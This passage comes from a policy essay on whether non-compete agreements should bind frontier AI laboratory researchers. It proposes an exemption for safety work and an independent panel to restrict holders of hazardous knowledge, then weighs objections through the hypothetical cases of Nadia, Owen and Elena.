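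Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of competition law may discourage laboratories from testing models together or sharing information about risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried in September 2026 to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law is already flexible enough. If Congress creates an exemption, it should exclude agreements about hiring, because laboratories can share a warning about a dangerous model without restricting where its testers may work.

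### A modified test

A better arrangement would keep the ordinary reasonableness test for commercial secrets, exempt protective work, and have someone other than the employer make decisions about hazardous knowledge.

Under the exemption, a court would not enforce a non-compete against a researcher whose new job was protective. The new employer would have to describe the job in writing and promise not to let the researcher help train more capable models until the non-compete would have ended. The old laboratory would have fourteen days to object and have to prove the description was false. If the new employer broke its promise, the old laboratory could sue it. The researcher's confidentiality agreement would still apply, so Nadia could use her skill at building monitors but not hand over the old laboratory's code.

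For hazardous knowledge, a laboratory could not impose a ban of its own. It would have to apply to an independent panel of judges and scientists who had security clearance and no financial stake in any laboratory. The panel could restrict someone's work only if:

- the person knows specific, unpublished information that would make a grave attack easier;
- a confidentiality order and the criminal law would not be enough;
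- the restriction covers only the work or recipients that create the danger, whether or not they compete with the laboratory;
- the panel reviews the restriction every six months and ends it when the danger has passed;
- the person receives full pay, including shares, for any work lost.

These conditions cover much the same points that a judge considers when assessing a non-compete, but they concern the public's interest, not the employer's. Only the panel could lift the restriction, so the laboratory could not trade it away. A fund supported by all frontier laboratories would pay the restricted researchers, and would continue to pay them if one of the laboratories failed. If 20 people a year each needed £400,000, the fund would spend £8 million a year, which is very little for companies of this size.

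| | Ordinary test | Modified test |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Probably waits six months | Starts at once on protective work |
| Owen | Probably waits six months | Probably waits six months, with no extension for safety |
| Elena | Free to join the start-up | Can join, but the panel may forbid particular tasks or contacts |

The panel might let Elena design medicines but forbid her to test how well AI models answer questions about pathogens, which would leave most of her profession open to her. Britain already makes it a crime to help someone develop a biological weapon, but that law is aimed at people who mean to help. It is less useful when an honest employee's careless colleagues leave her notes where others can find them. The panel's order would still be hard to enforce abroad, although a government can ask another government for help more easily than a company can.

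### Objections

The exemption depends on a distinction that researchers find hard to draw. Training models with human feedback began partly as a way to make them do what people want, but it also helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT. If Nadia's monitors allow a rival to sell its agents sooner, her old laboratory could reasonably say that she is helping a competitor. The written promise deals with obvious abuses, but it can't stop her from giving useful advice to the training team. Some mistakes would be inevitable, but in most cases the old laboratory would lose only a few months' advantage, which seems acceptable in exchange for letting safety researchers move.

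Laboratories might respond by telling their safety researchers less. This is a real risk, but California's experience is somewhat reassuring. Laboratories there operate without non-competes and still employ safety researchers, and they let at least some of them work closely with the people who train the models.

The panel could also discourage dangerous-capability testing. A laboratory that never checks whether its models could assist a biological attack will have no employees who know how they could, so it will have nobody to restrict. A biologist might also refuse a testing job that could limit her career for years. Paying people from a shared fund and imposing a legal duty to test would both help, but neither would remove the problem.

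A government could abuse the panel's power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which examines how countries could check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research, Scher (2026) warns that badly protected measures could lead to political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that democracies should try to keep researchers through better funding and a sense of public purpose rather than copy China's coercive controls. A laboratory might also ask the panel to restrict a tester in retaliation for criticism. The law would need to ensure that anyone under an order can still warn a regulator and can challenge the order in court.

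Restricting a person may also achieve very little. Scher notes that AI research secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, far too many for a panel to consider one by one. He also expects AI systems to do much of the research, and anyone who has a copy of such a system can make more. In Elena's case, the model she tested may be able to give an attacker much of the help she could. Her knowledge is more dangerous than the model only while she can correct mistakes it still makes, and that advantage will shrink as models improve.

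This is a strong reason to use the panel rarely. If the laboratory leaves the model's weights easy to steal or its refusals easy to get past, an order against Elena will protect hardly anyone.
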